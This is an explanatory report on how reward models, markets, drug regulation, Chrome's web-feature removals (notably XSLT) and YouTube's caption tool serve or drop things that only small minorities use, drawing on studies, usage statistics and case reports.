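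They propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. A measure of how much variation the model could explain was at least 0.77 for either kind of judgement alone, but fell to 0.53 for the mixture. The drop correctly indicated that the model lacked information affecting the judgements. A wide range of scores could alert developers to a neglected minority, but only if the data include members of that minority.

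### One reward for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result. When groups want different things, a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a given group by at least

*C* × *ε* × (1 − *η*)

Here *η* is the group's share of the feedback, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are and *C* depends on the technical set-up. The minimum loss grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more distinctive. But 1 − *η* only doubles as the group shrinks from half of the feedback to almost none, so in this formula the distinctiveness of the group's preferences can affect the minimum loss much more than the group's size does.

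In the experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column shows the average of the two scores, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
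| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model did worse than chance for the minority. Yet a developer who checked only the weighted average would have seen a slightly better score than with equal groups.

MaxMin-RLHF groups users by their choices, trains a reward model for each group and then improves the language model for whichever group is worst off. This resembles the worst-case training that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for systems whose users leave. By the minority's standards, a model trained on feedback that was 10:1 majority to minority beat the starting model only 45% of the time, while the MaxMin model beat it 60% of the time. The majority also did slightly better under MaxMin, at 57.5% compared with 55%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which used only 50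 prompts.

MaxMin helps the worst-off group but doesn't give strong needs their full weight. In the 60/40 example, it would give answer A ten times out of eleven, because users in both groups would then gain the same average of 0.91. The total gain would be 91, more than the 60 from majority voting but far below the 400 from always giving B. If the model could identify each user's group, it could give everyone their preferred answer, for a total of 460.

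Several 2026 papers move in that direction. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model that mostly reflects the majority and trains it further on data from a minority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) evaluates each answer against the standards of its own preference group, so that a large group doesn't outweigh a small one. But according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied social choice theory or other methods designed for diverse preferences to widely available models.

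It is also unclear how well any of these methods would work for very small groups. Even at 10:1, the minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment made up 9% of users, and its preferences were consistent enough for an algorithm to detect. *PAFO* requires group membership to be known during training. A group of one user in 10,000 would provide little data for either method. Sorting people by their past choices also can't identify needs that arise only occasionally, such as freezing a stolen bank card.

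## Market data: books, music and medicines

Unlike most experiments, which last weeks, sales records can cover years. They also reflect what it costs to keep an item available. Sellers of books, recorded music and medicines can all see how few people want a given item, but supplying it can cost anywhere from almost nothing to more than a billion dollars.

### What readers gained from obscure books

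In 2000, a large physical bookshop stocked at most about 100,000 of the 2.3 million titles in print, while Amazon offered most of them. In 2003, Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu, in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated how much buyers gained from the wider choice. Amazon published each title's sales rank but not its sales, so they took a sample of titles with known sales and fitted a curve:

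ln(weekly sales) = 10.526 − 0.871 × ln(rank)

On this curve, the 100th most popular book sells about 675 copies a week, the 100,000th sells between one and two, and the millionth sells one copy every four or five weeks. Books ranked below 100,000th account for 39% of Amazon's sales.

To a shopper, a book that no shop stocks might as well have an infinite price. The gain from stocking it is what buyers would lose at that price after switching to other books, which is its value over the next best alternative. If a 1% rise in a book's price lowers its sales by *e*%, and *e* is the same at every price, the gain is

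sales / (*e* − 1)

The researchers inferred from profit margins in the book trade that *e* was between 1.56 and 1.79. Book revenue was $24.6 billion in 2000 and about 6% of purchases were online, so niche titles brought in roughly $576 million. Dividing that by *e* − 1 (0.79 and 0.56) gives nearly the published estimate of buyers' gain, $731 million to $1.03 billion, which is more than they paid for the books.

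Much of that gain comes from the assumed shape of demand, which allows for a few readers who would pay many times the cover price. If demand fell in a straight line instead, the gain would be sales / (2*e*), or only $160 million to $185 million. Sales figures at ordinary prices can't show which shape is more accurate, because they don't include how much the keenest readers would have paid.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith repeated the exercise in *A Longer Tail?* (2009), using 2008 data on 1,598 titles. They replaced the straight line with one that could bend, because very obscure books sell even less than the old formula predicts. The new method put niche books at 36.7% of Amazon's sales, compared with 82.6% under the old one. The estimates for 2000 were therefore probably too high, as they acknowledge.

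The estimated gain to buyers in 2008 was $3.93 billion to $5.04 billion, about five times the earlier figure. Book revenue had risen by half, and the online share of purchases had grown from 6% to between 21% and 30%. Those two changes are enough to explain the whole increase, without any growth in the taste for obscure books.

### Why hits can still dominate

Data on music and video, by contrast, seemed to show demand concentrated in the most popular titles. In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?*, Elberse (2008) found that the top 10% of tracks on the music service Rhapsody received 78% of plays. At Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post, the top 10% of titles accounted for 48% of rentals. In American video sales between 2000 and 2005, the number of titles selling only a few copies in a given week almost doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled.

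The two sets of findings are compatible because Elberse measured popularity as a percentage of the catalogue, while the book researchers asked how many titles a physical shop had room for. On the book researchers' curve for 2000, the top 10% of books, or 230,000 titles, would account for about 70% of sales, and the books below 100,000th place would account for 39%. These shares add up to more than 100% because books between 100,000th and 230,000th place count as hits on Elberse's definition and as niche titles on the book researchers' definition.

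Chris Anderson, who popularised the idea of the long tail, made much the same point in reply to Elberse, according to Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits* (2008). Elberse's figures illustrate it. The top 1% of Rhapsody's tracks, about as many as a typical Wal-Mart stocked, received 32% of plays, while the remaining 68% went to tracks such a store had no room for.

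The internet can also strengthen both niche products and bestsellers. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, attribute the long tail and the dominance of a few stars to the same changes in technology. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, found that a retailer's online sales were less concentrated than its catalogue sales, even for the same products at the same prices. Easier searching evidently helped niche products even without a wider range on offer.

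Elberse also has some evidence on how much customers valued obscure films. Quickflix customers rated them lower than popular ones. People who rented from the most obscure tenth of the catalogue took 8% of their rentals from it and 34% from the most popular tenth. "It is a myth that obscure books, films, and songs are treasured," she concludes, though her sales data don't include books.

The average rating of obscure films combines films made for a small audience with bad films, so a few obscure titles may still matter a great deal to someone. But the ratings are evidence against the assumption in Besbes and colleagues' model that each fan values an item more when it has fewer fans.

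### Songs whose success nobody could predict

A bookseller can see how an existing book sells before deciding whether to keep it, but a record company has to decide whether to release a song before anyone has bought it. As recording and distribution became cheaper, the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) asked how much American listeners would have lost if only a third of the songs released in 2011 had come out.

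The loss depends on which third of the songs is dropped. If record companies could predict sales perfectly, they would drop the songs that were going to sell worst, and listeners would lose $0.51 million. In practice, companies have to guess. Aguiar and Waldfogel's forecast, based on information such as the artist's past sales, the genre and the record label, explained about a third of the variation in songs' appeal. Dropping the songs with the worst forecasts would cost listeners $10.09 million, nearly 20 times as much, because some of those songs became hits.

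The sums are small partly because the calculation removes only one year's releases and leaves all earlier music on sale. The ratio between them is more reliable because it barely changes with different estimates of demand, though it depends on how predictable success is. So removing songs based on predicted use does far more damage than removing them based on actual use.

The smaller figure is still weak evidence that little-used songs don't matter. The model estimates each song's appeal from its market share, so any song with few buyers gets a low estimate. It would give the same estimate to a song that 50 people bought and play at every family funeral as to one that 50 people bought and forgot.

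### Spotify's 1,000-stream rule

Since April 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties on a track only if people streamed it at least 1,000 times in the previous 12 months. To prevent manipulation, it also requires a minimum number of listeners. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* doesn't disclose that number, but Complete Music Update's *Artists from South East Europe at risk of cultural erasure* puts it at 50. The rule doesn't affect songwriters' royalties. Tracks that don't qualify stay on the service, so listeners lose nothing directly.

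Spotify's main argument is that the money rarely reached artists. Tracks below the threshold earned an average of $0.03 a month. Distributors, which collect royalties for artists, usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before a withdrawal, and withdrawals usually cost $1 to $20. At $0.03 a month, a track would take more than five years to earn even $2. Spotify also wants to discourage fraudsters who upload thousands of tracks and stream each one a little.

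Together, the small payments made up about 0.5% of royalties. Spotify puts this at tens of millions of dollars a year, and The Quietus' *Spotify Officially Demonetises All Uploads With Under 1,000 Streams* puts it at up to $40 million. Spotify keeps none of this money and divides it among the tracks that qualify, which each earn about 0.5% more.

The rule affects a small share of listening but probably a large share of tracks. According to Radio Facts, streaming services held 253 million tracks in 2025, and about 224 million of them (88%) had 1,000 streams or fewer that year. These figures cover all services, so the share on Spotify alone may differ.

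The argument about withdrawals is strongest for a hobbyist with one song. A label withdraws money for its whole catalogue, so small amounts can add up. At the average of $0.03 per track a month, a label with 10,000 tracks below the threshold would lose $3,600 a year, or more if many of them were just below it. *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry* (2025), from IMPALA, which represents independent music companies in Europe, objects that the rule can disproportionately affect labels and artists with only some tracks above the threshold.

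A Bulgarian trade group surveyed 71 labels and artists in South East Europe for *Impact Analysis of Spotify’s 1,000-Stream Policy on Artist Revenue* (2025). About 65% reported a significant effect on revenue, and Complete Music Update reports that 92% opposed the policy. According to Loudest's *Spotify’s 1,000-Stream Threshold Faces Criticism From Southeast European Indie Labels*, Spotify replied that the sample was small and that its payouts to many rights holders had risen.

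The survey is weak evidence of how much money labels lost, since those with a grievance had more reason to answer. But it does show that labels with large catalogues and small audiences are the most exposed. The Trichordist's *Spotify’s Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business* (2025) raises a different objection, that Spotify still earns advertising revenue from tracks it no longer pays for.

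The threshold was still 1,000 streams in July 2026. A song that unexpectedly takes off loses little, because it earns royalties on all its streams from the month it qualifies. Music that a few people play year after year keeps losing royalties.

### Neighbours with the same tastes

A uniform threshold is harder to reach for a singer whose language has two million speakers than for one whose language has a hundred million. This is an example of a preference externality, the economist Joel Waldfogel's term for the way people are better served when more of those around them want the same things (*Preference Externalities*, 2003).

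In most markets, other buyers with your tastes may push up the price, but when a product has a high fixed cost, they help pay for it. Lisa George and Waldfogel found in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* (2003) that American newspaper readers, like radio listeners, benefit mainly from a larger population of their own racial group.

Online shops make buyers less dependent on their neighbours' tastes. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite research by Sinai and Waldfogel showing that locally isolated consumers use the internet more. They also cite Quan and Williams, who warn that estimates of the long tail's benefits can be too high because physical shops already adapt their stock to local tastes. A bookshop in a fishing port, for example, may carry a book on knots that is obscure nationally. The people who gain most from online shops may therefore be those whose interests are unusual where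 they live, even if those interests are common nationally.

### Medicines with few patients

Amazon could serve isolated readers without a subsidy or special rule because listing another book costs almost nothing once someone has written and published it. A medicine is also cheap to list, and often cheap to make, but a company must first discover it and test it in people. Pooling patients worldwide helps spread that cost, but many rare diseases still have too few patients to cover it.

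In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn measured the effect of market size on the number of new drugs. A good new drug can create its own market, so comparing popular and unpopular drugs directly would have been misleading. They instead used changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies could not influence. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the potential market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take. A 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to a 4% to 6% increase in the number of new drugs of that type.

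A later study, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), found a much smaller effect, with about 0.23% more new drugs for each 1% increase in market size. Both studies found that larger markets attract more new drugs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The later study also estimated that each additional new drug requires about $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

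A company that has to earn $2.5 billion from a drug over ten years needs $125 a year from each patient if there are two million patients, and $125,000 if there are 2,000. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller and cheaper, so the real gap is narrower, but the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the number of patients.

In *Does Misery Love Company?* (2003), Frank Lichtenberg and Waldfogel found that people with common conditions have more drugs to choose from and are more likely to take one. When too few people share an illness, they can be left with no treatment at all, which is more serious than having little they like on the radio.

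### What the Orphan Drug Act changed

According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases reached the market in the decade before 1983. That year, Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, named after medicines that no company would adopt. The act barred the FDA for seven years from approving a competitor's version of the same drug for the same rare disease. It also gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter of the cost from 2018. In terms of Spence's theory of product selection, the credit lowers the fixed cost, and the exclusive period lets the seller collect more of the drug's value.

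Approvals then rose sharply. Fermaglich and Miller's *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions targeted by orphan drug designations and approvals* (2023) counted 882 orphan designations that had led to at least one approval by the end of 2022, covering 392 diseases. In 2024, 26 of the 50 new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre were for rare diseases.

The Orphan Drug Act was only one cause of the growth in drugs for rare diseases, because genetics and biotechnology also advanced and insurers began to pay much higher prices. In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), Wesley Yin tried to isolate the Act's effect by tracking new clinical trials. He found that it led to a significant and lasting increase in trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest.

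This is to be expected from a tax credit that pays only part of the cost. If a drug costs $400 million to develop and a credit covers $100 million, the company still needs to earn $300 million. It may be able to do that with 100,000 patients but not with 100. Of roughly 7,000 known rare diseases, 392 (less than 6%) have an approved drug. Another obstacle, besides money, is that researchers don't yet understand many of these diseases well enough to treat them.

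### Subsidies for profitable drugs

The original Orphan Drug Act required a company to show that it couldn't expect to recover its costs from American sales. In 1984, Congress made the law easier to use by also covering any disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. But the number of patients doesn't measure how much a company can earn from them. According to the market research firm Evaluate, among the 100 best-selling drugs in the United States in 2018, orphan drugs cost an average of about $151,000 per patient per year, compared with about $34,000 for the others.

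A count can also be low because it was taken early. In March 2020, the FDA gave orphan status to remdesivir, Gilead's treatment for Covid-19, because fewer than 200,000 Americans had the disease at the time. Gilead gave up the status within days, after public criticism.

Companies can also seek orphan status for one use of a drug that already sells widely. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs had first won approval for common conditions. They included Humira, an arthritis treatment and then the world's best-selling medicine. Patients with a rare disease benefit if a company tests an existing drug on them, and the exclusive period covers only the rare use. But the public may be paying for trials that the company would have run anyway.

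A similar dispute arose over Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which now negotiates the prices of some expensive drugs. Until 2025, a drug was exempt from negotiation if its only approved uses were for a single rare disease. Companies argued that this discouraged them from testing the drug on a second rare disease. In July 2025, Congress extended the exemption to drugs approved for several rare diseases, provided they have no other approved uses. It also stopped counting the years when a drug qualifies for the exemption towards the waiting period before negotiation.

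The Congressional Budget Office first estimated that these changes would cost $4.9 billion over ten years, then raised the estimate to $8.8 billion in October 2025. The change to the waiting period delays negotiation for Keytruda, a cancer drug that was first approved for a rare cancer and now has sales of more than $25 billion a year. Some of the cost will therefore come from protecting sales that no longer depend on a rare disease.

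For the rarest diseases, it may be more effective to lower the fixed cost. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia began treating a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. In *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (2025), Musunuru, Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues report that the baby could then eat more protein and needed less medication, though one patient and a short follow-up can't establish how well the method works. In November 2025, the FDA's leaders proposed a way to approve such treatments on evidence from a few patients. If developers can reuse most of the design and safety testing from one mutation to the next, a treatment for a few dozen people might not need to earn as much as an ordinary drug.

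## Chrome's record of removing rarely used web features

Sales records seldom show what happens to people when a product disappears. Public records about Google's Chrome browser provide some of this information for web features, which are the things a browser lets a website do, such as play a video or open a pop-up window. Chrome's developers discuss in public which features to remove, state how much people use them, and often note afterwards what went wrong. If Chrome drops a feature, pages that rely on it may stop working, including pages that nobody maintains any more.

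Chrome shares most of its code with Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017) explains how the project judges removals. Three senior reviewers must approve any change that deliberately breaks pages in more than a trivial way. Between April 2013 and March 2017, the project analysed over 200 such proposals and approved some plan for about 85% of them. Developers presumably proposed features that already looked safe to remove, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the reviewers were careless.

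### Counting page views

The reviewers' main measure is the share of page views in which a page uses the feature. Chrome collects this from people who share usage statistics with Google. Chromium gives a rule of thumb for reading it, along with a figure of 771 billion page views a month:

| Share of page views | Rating | What that share amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Large | About 300 page views a second |
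| 0.001% | Small but not trivial | About 3 a second |
| Below 0.00001% | Trivial | Less than one every 34 seconds |

Chromium's example, 0.0001%, falls between the last two rows. A removal at that level would affect 771,000 page views a month. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so serious breakage on that scale would frustrate someone about every three seconds. The total of 771 billion monthly page views is roughly ten years old, and the numbers are probably higher now.

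However, page views don't measure how many people use a feature. The 771,000 views could come from 771,000 people who each need the feature once a month, or from about 26,000 who need it every day. The measure also gives little weight to sites where people stay on one page for a long time, such as games, because three hours on a single page can count as one view, while a few minutes of browsing the news can count as twenty.

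### Similar counts, different harm

Chromium lists past removals as examples for reviewers. Here are five of them, from most to least used:

| Removed feature | Share of page views | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Images embedded as text in certain drawings | Over 0.01% | Some icons vanished, but nobody reported a problem for at least three releases |
| showModalDialog, which opens a window and pauses the page until the user responds | Under 0.006% | A lot of pain for users and developers, especially in companies |
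| SVGPathSeg, a tool for editing the outlines of drawings | About 0.001% | Many complaints, which a replacement library reduced |
| Parts of a page loaded over FTP, an old way to transfer files | 0.0003% | No reported complaints |
| Frames that show files stored by the browser ("filesystem:" addresses) | 0.0000008% | Severe failures and emergency fixes |

Pages used the FTP feature 375 times as often as the filesystem one, but only the filesystem removal caused an emergency. At 771 billion page views a month, the filesystem feature's 0.0000008% share is about 6,200 views a month, or 200 a day. That is far below the level Chromium calls trivial, and the developers thought they could skip the usual warning period. But some users were customers who ran Chrome on kiosks, which typically do a single job. A kiosk may open one page in the morning and show it all day, which would help explain the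 low count. Chrome restored the feature for the type of app these customers used.

Once a feature is rarely used, the number of uses is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its removal will do. Much of the harm depends on whether developers have another way to do the same thing. Sites that relied on showModalDialog to pause a page had no good substitute, whereas a missing icon seldom stops anyone from using a page. The drawings case also went well partly because Chromium's developers contacted the most affected sites in advance and prevented at least one likely emergency.

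These examples can't show how often removals go wrong. Chromium chose them to teach reviewers, so surprises are probably overrepresented. All five features were also used on well below 0.1% of page views, and usage counts would presumably predict harm better across a wider range.

### Companies that don't report

Some of these errors arose because the usage count left people out. The Chromium project warns that the count misses organisations that switch off reporting, users in China (where the network blocks Google's servers), and other browsers built on Chromium's code. These gaps matter more because the features the missing people use can differ from everyone else's. Companies, for example, often run internal web applications that exist nowhere else, some of them very old.

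Suppose 5% of all page views come from inside companies, and 1% of those use a feature that nobody else needs. The feature's true share is then 0.05% of page views. Now suppose that everyone outside companies reports their usage, but only one in twenty company page views is reported to Google. Out of a million page views, Google would receive 950,000 from outside companies and 2,500 from inside, of which 25 would use the feature. The measured share would be 0.0026%, about nineteen times too low. Collecting more data from users outside companies wouldn't correct this error.

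A feature that only companies use can also look safe to remove on the two checks that usually back up usage data. HTTP Archive, a public survey of how popular websites work, often misses company sites because search engines can't index them. The other check is to release changes to volunteers first. Chromium treats even one or two complaints at that stage as a serious warning, because it expects about a hundred times as much trouble after the general release, but companies rarely run the test versions.

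Chrome once stopped pages from opening pop-up windows as the user left them. The change broke a major business application, and the customer waited eight days for a fix. Chrome later reintroduced the change with a setting that let companies opt out. Since late 2022, the project has tried to put a remote switch on any risky change, so it can undo mistakes without releasing a new version. A remote switch doesn't make usage counts more accurate, but it greatly reduces the harm from errors if someone notices and complains.

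### What else reviewers consider

Chromium's other criteria cover much of what a usage count omits. Reviewers assess how badly pages would break, sometimes by inspecting a random sample of affected sites. They treat a removal as high risk if it takes away any capability, however minor, that developers can't get another way. In the rule for keeping a feature, the severity of breakage roughly indicates the value of a use, and the search for alternatives roughly indicates the value of the best substitute.

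The lack of a good substitute can make a feature harder to remove, which protects the small group that relies on it. One company convinced Chrome's developers that its application would become too slow without WebSQL, a way for websites to store data on a user's computer. Chrome could retire WebSQL only after introducing a fast alternative and showing that it worked. The lack of widely supported substitutes for a handful of uses also helped stop the removal of SMIL, a system for animating drawings.

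Reviewers accept more breakage if a change improves security or speed, or brings Chrome into line with other browsers. A removal can also come with a temporary opt-out for websites, companies or individual users. Chromium starts from the principle that the vast majority of websites should work forever, but this doesn't give any feature the absolute protection that British rules give some phone boxes.

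### Why features go

For a more systematic view, Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues (2019), in *Web Feature Deprecation*, examined 123 announcements from two and a half years of Chrome's development. To deprecate a feature is to warn developers that a later version will remove it. Developers abandoned or withdrew six of the proposals, and the researchers, from the University of California, San Diego and Google, sorted the other 117 by reason. They also calculated a threshold for each reason, which is the level of use that most past cases fell below:

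| Reason | Features | Threshold on Windows, share of page views |
|---|---|---|
| To make the web less confusing for developers | 26 | 0.13% |
| Security | 25 | 0.04% |
| No longer in the official standard | 23 | 0.02% |
| Never became a standard | 19 | 0.02% |
| The standard changed | 12 | 0.002% |
| Faulty or inconsistent behaviour | 12 | 0.02% |

Developers wanted to remove these features for reasons other than low use, and the usage count helped determine whether they could. The count still matters a great deal, because a wrong one can lead reviewers to approve a removal they would otherwise have stopped. But the record doesn't support the idea that Chrome looks for unpopular features and deletes them. From 2014 to July 2018, Chrome added 742 features and deprecated 219.

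The thresholds describe past practice, not how much breakage users can tolerate. The threshold for tidying up is three times the one for security, although one might expect security to have the highest. Mirian and colleagues acknowledge that intuition and anecdote shaped the earlier decisions, so thresholds based on them may repeat old habits. Chrome's general limit at the time was 0.03% of page views, thirty times the level that Chromium calls small but not trivial. Part of the difference may be that a deprecation is only a warning, and use can fall before the removal.

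The study also found two ways the count could mislead even when people reported their usage. Developers often added a counter only when they were already considering a removal, sometimes because a reviewer told them to after the announcement, so reviewers had no history to show whether use was falling or just varying with the season. In another case, reviewers approved a deprecation because use across all devices was below 0.03%, but that overall figure hid much heavier use on Android phones, where it was 0.23% two months after the announcement.

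The harm from removing a feature is harder to measure than the feature's use. Mirian and colleagues define a successful deprecation as one that ends in removal without users noticing or developers strongly objecting. They add that a deprecation may still be a good choice if "a vocal minority" objects. This standard is reasonable for a browser with billions of users, but a removal that severely harmed a few people would count as a success if they didn't complain to Google.

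### The case of XSLT

The removal of XSLT (Extensible Stylesheet Language Transformations) tested nearly all of these criteria. XSLT turns data in the XML format into a readable web page. For example, a temperature sensor can publish its readings as XML with a link to a stylesheet, a file of instructions for laying them out. The browser then combines the two into a page, so the sensor needs no extra software.

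Browsers began to support XSLT in 1999 but never moved beyond its first version. Developers had discussed dropping it in the early and mid-2010s, according to *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025), and Mason Freed of Google raised the question again in August 2025. That October, Freed formally proposed removing it in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2025). The makers of Firefox and Safari also supported removal.

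Freed reported that websites called XSLT from a program on between 0.01% and 0.1% of page loads. The average was about 0.05%, fifty times the 0.001% he gives as the typical threshold for removal. The other method, a line at the top of an XML file that points to a stylesheet, was used on only about 0.001% of page loads. A few days later, Freed and Röttsches (2025), in *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, put total use at about 0.02%, without explaining the difference. Even the lower figure would be over 150 million page views a month at Chromium's old traffic estimate.

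Chrome made an exception for security reasons. It relied on the libxslt library, written in an older style of code in which small memory mistakes can let an attacker run programs on someone's computer. Researchers had repeatedly found serious flaws in the library, and nobody maintained it for about six months of 2025. A malicious website can make a browser run XSLT even if the user has never knowingly needed it, so all users bore the risk of a feature that benefited visitors to a small number of sites. Low use also increased the risk, because rarely used code gets less maintenance and fewer security checks.

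This is a strong reason to drop libxslt, but a weaker reason to drop XSLT itself. Chromium plans to replace another vulnerable library, its XML parser, with a safer one. When a developer asked whether a safe rewrite could bring XSLT back, Freed replied that this wasn't the current plan. Others asked why Chrome couldn't build in the replacement code that Google was offering to website owners. Chris Harrelson, one of the reviewers, answered that adding and maintaining it would be much harder than it seemed. A secure version would thus have taken the same work however few people used XSLT, and Google evidently didn't think such low use justified it.

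### The objection from government sites

Freed acknowledges that most developers who commented in public opposed the removal. He links to several of their discussions, including a Reddit thread whose poster warns in the title that the removal will break multiple government sites. If it does, page views may be a particularly poor guide to the harm, since people can go years without looking up an official record and then need it urgently.

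But a site that uses XSLT may still work without it. Some have a fallback, and others use it only for a minor part of the page. Freed found that about 75% of the sites that used XSLT showed no visible damage when he disabled it. Adding one line that loads Google's replacement code fixed 82% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such sites, about 250 would break, the extra line would fix about 205 of those, and about 45 would need something else.

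If those 45 sites receive average traffic and total use is 0.05%, they account for about 0.002% of page views, still twice the usual threshold. If total use is 0.02%, the lower estimate, their share is just under the threshold. Both calculations assume that the owners of the other 205 sites add the line, which is unlikely for sites that nobody maintains. Internal company sites may also differ from those Freed could test.

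Google offered more help than most organisations do when they remove something. It began warning developers a year in advance. Until 17 August 2027, website owners can register for an exemption that keeps XSLT working for their visitors, and companies can keep it working on computers they manage. Individual users can install an extension that does much the same job. On pages that need XSLT, Chrome shows a banner that links to a search for such extensions.

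The banner helps people who find out the feature is gone only when they need it, such as owners of old measuring devices that nobody can update. An employee whose company blocks extensions would still need help from the IT department.

### What broke

Chrome 158 switched XSLT off on 17 November 2026 for everyone who lacked an exemption. The most visible effect was on sitemaps, files that list a website's pages for search engines. Many sites use XSLT to make these files readable for people too. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an article that its publisher labels as written by AI, checked 50 well-known websites. Of the 36 with a readable sitemap, nine used XSLT, including the sites of the national statistics agency and two large banks.

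Chrome now shows those nine sitemaps as raw code, but search engines never used the formatted version. *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken* (Taylor, 2026) advises site owners against unnecessary repairs. A quarter of the readable sitemaps relied on XSLT, far above its share of page views, yet almost nobody lost anything of value. Although page views can understate the harm of removing a feature, this case shows that counting websites can exaggerate it.

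Business software faced a more serious threat. These are the main products whose makers or users received warnings before the switch-off:

| Product | Expected problem without XSLT | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GoFileRoom, from Thomson Reuters | Several blank screens | An update in preparation |
| Mosaic, from the software company Access | All forms blank and their data inaccessible | Version 26.1 |
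| K2, from Nintex | Software might stop working properly | Updates for supported versions |
| Remote Desktop Web Access, from Microsoft | Access page can fail | Workarounds, with a fix pending in October |

The GoFileRoom case shows that early testing can reach business users. When Chrome's test versions disabled XSLT in March 2026, Thomson Reuters published *Google Chrome v146 compatibility issue with GoFileRoom*, which told customers to turn off automatic browser updates. The company later corrected the notice because the change hadn't affected the ordinary version of Chrome. Customers who kept updates off for long would have missed other security fixes, even though the removal was meant to improve security.

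Willson's *Browser changes affecting Mosaic forms* warns customers that staff and outside users will see a blank screen instead of a form if their version of Mosaic is older than 26.1. Nintex's *XSLT deprecation in Google Chrome browser* urges customers to install its updates before 17 November and suggests the company exemption as a stopgap.

Even Microsoft, a browser maker, had a product that depended on the feature. Its remote desktop page, which lets employees reach their work computers, still lacked a fix on 8 October, according to Windows Forum's *KB5130994* (2026). Spcnet.it's *XSLT disattivato in Edge da dicembre* (2026) predicted no effect on most modern websites but described the risk to such systems as real.

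These notices show that important software depended on XSLT, but they don't show that it failed after 17 November. The clearest evidence of changes since then concerns sitemaps, where the damage is cosmetic. Early warnings and updates may have prevented most of the harm. It is too soon to be confident, because organisations with an exemption haven't lost anything yet, and those that don't share usage data may have problems that Google can't see.

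Microsoft plans to disable XSLT in its Edge browser in mid-December 2026 and end its own temporary exemption in summer 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026). After that, companies that have postponed replacing XSLT will no longer be able to turn it back on with a setting in the current version of Chrome or Edge.

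## Case reports: captions and voice assistants

Most companies publish far less about the features they remove than Chrome's developers do, perhaps only a short notice with one percentage. YouTube, Google and Amazon all cited low use when they withdrew features that some people would have found hard to replace. It takes some work to tell who relied on those features, and whether low use was the real reason for removing them.

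### Captions written by viewers

Until 28 September 2020, YouTube's Community Contributions tool let viewers write captions for other people's videos, in the original language or in translation. When YouTube announced the tool's closure that summer, it said that fewer than 0.001% of channels had published viewer-written captions in the previous month, and that such captions appeared on less than 0.2% of watch time, according to The Limping Chicken, a British deaf news blog.

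The second limit is 200 times the first. The two figures measure slightly different things, since captions from earlier years still count towards watch time, but the gap also reflects how unevenly viewers are spread across channels. *The Impact of YouTube Removing Community-Contributed Closed Captions*, by the volunteer archiving group Data Horde, makes the same point by putting the roughly 16,000 channels with over a million subscribers at 0.0005% of the total. That percentage looks wrong, since it would imply 3.2 billion channels, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

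Suppose 100 channels out of 10 million, or 0.001%, publish viewer-written captions, and 1% of every audience is deaf. The captions can reach up to 500 deaf people if each of those channels has 500 viewers, and up to 500,000 if each has 500,000 viewers, even though the share of channels with captions is the same.

Watch time is a better measure, but it includes everyone's viewing. Suppose deaf people account for 1% of all watch time, and for half of the 0.2% of watch time that has viewer-written captions. Those captions would cover a tenth of what deaf people watch. The true figure could be much lower, particularly if most of the captions were translations for hearing viewers abroad, but neither of YouTube's percentages rules out a tenth.

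### What the volunteers counted

In the last weeks before YouTube switched off the editor, volunteers scanned over 50 million videos to save what viewers had written. Data Horde's *YouTube Community Contributions Archive Now Available* reports that 207,785 of the scanned videos (0.4%) had captions, titles or descriptions from viewers, and that 93,499 of those had published viewer captions. The archive credits 83,563 caption volunteers, who worked on an average of 1.47 sets of captions each.

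The 0.4% figure also has a denominator problem, because most videos never had the tool switched on. The archive holds 406,394 videos that had the tool on and contained some text, and viewers had contributed to 51% of them. That share is probably too high, because the archive would leave out videos that had the tool on but no text.

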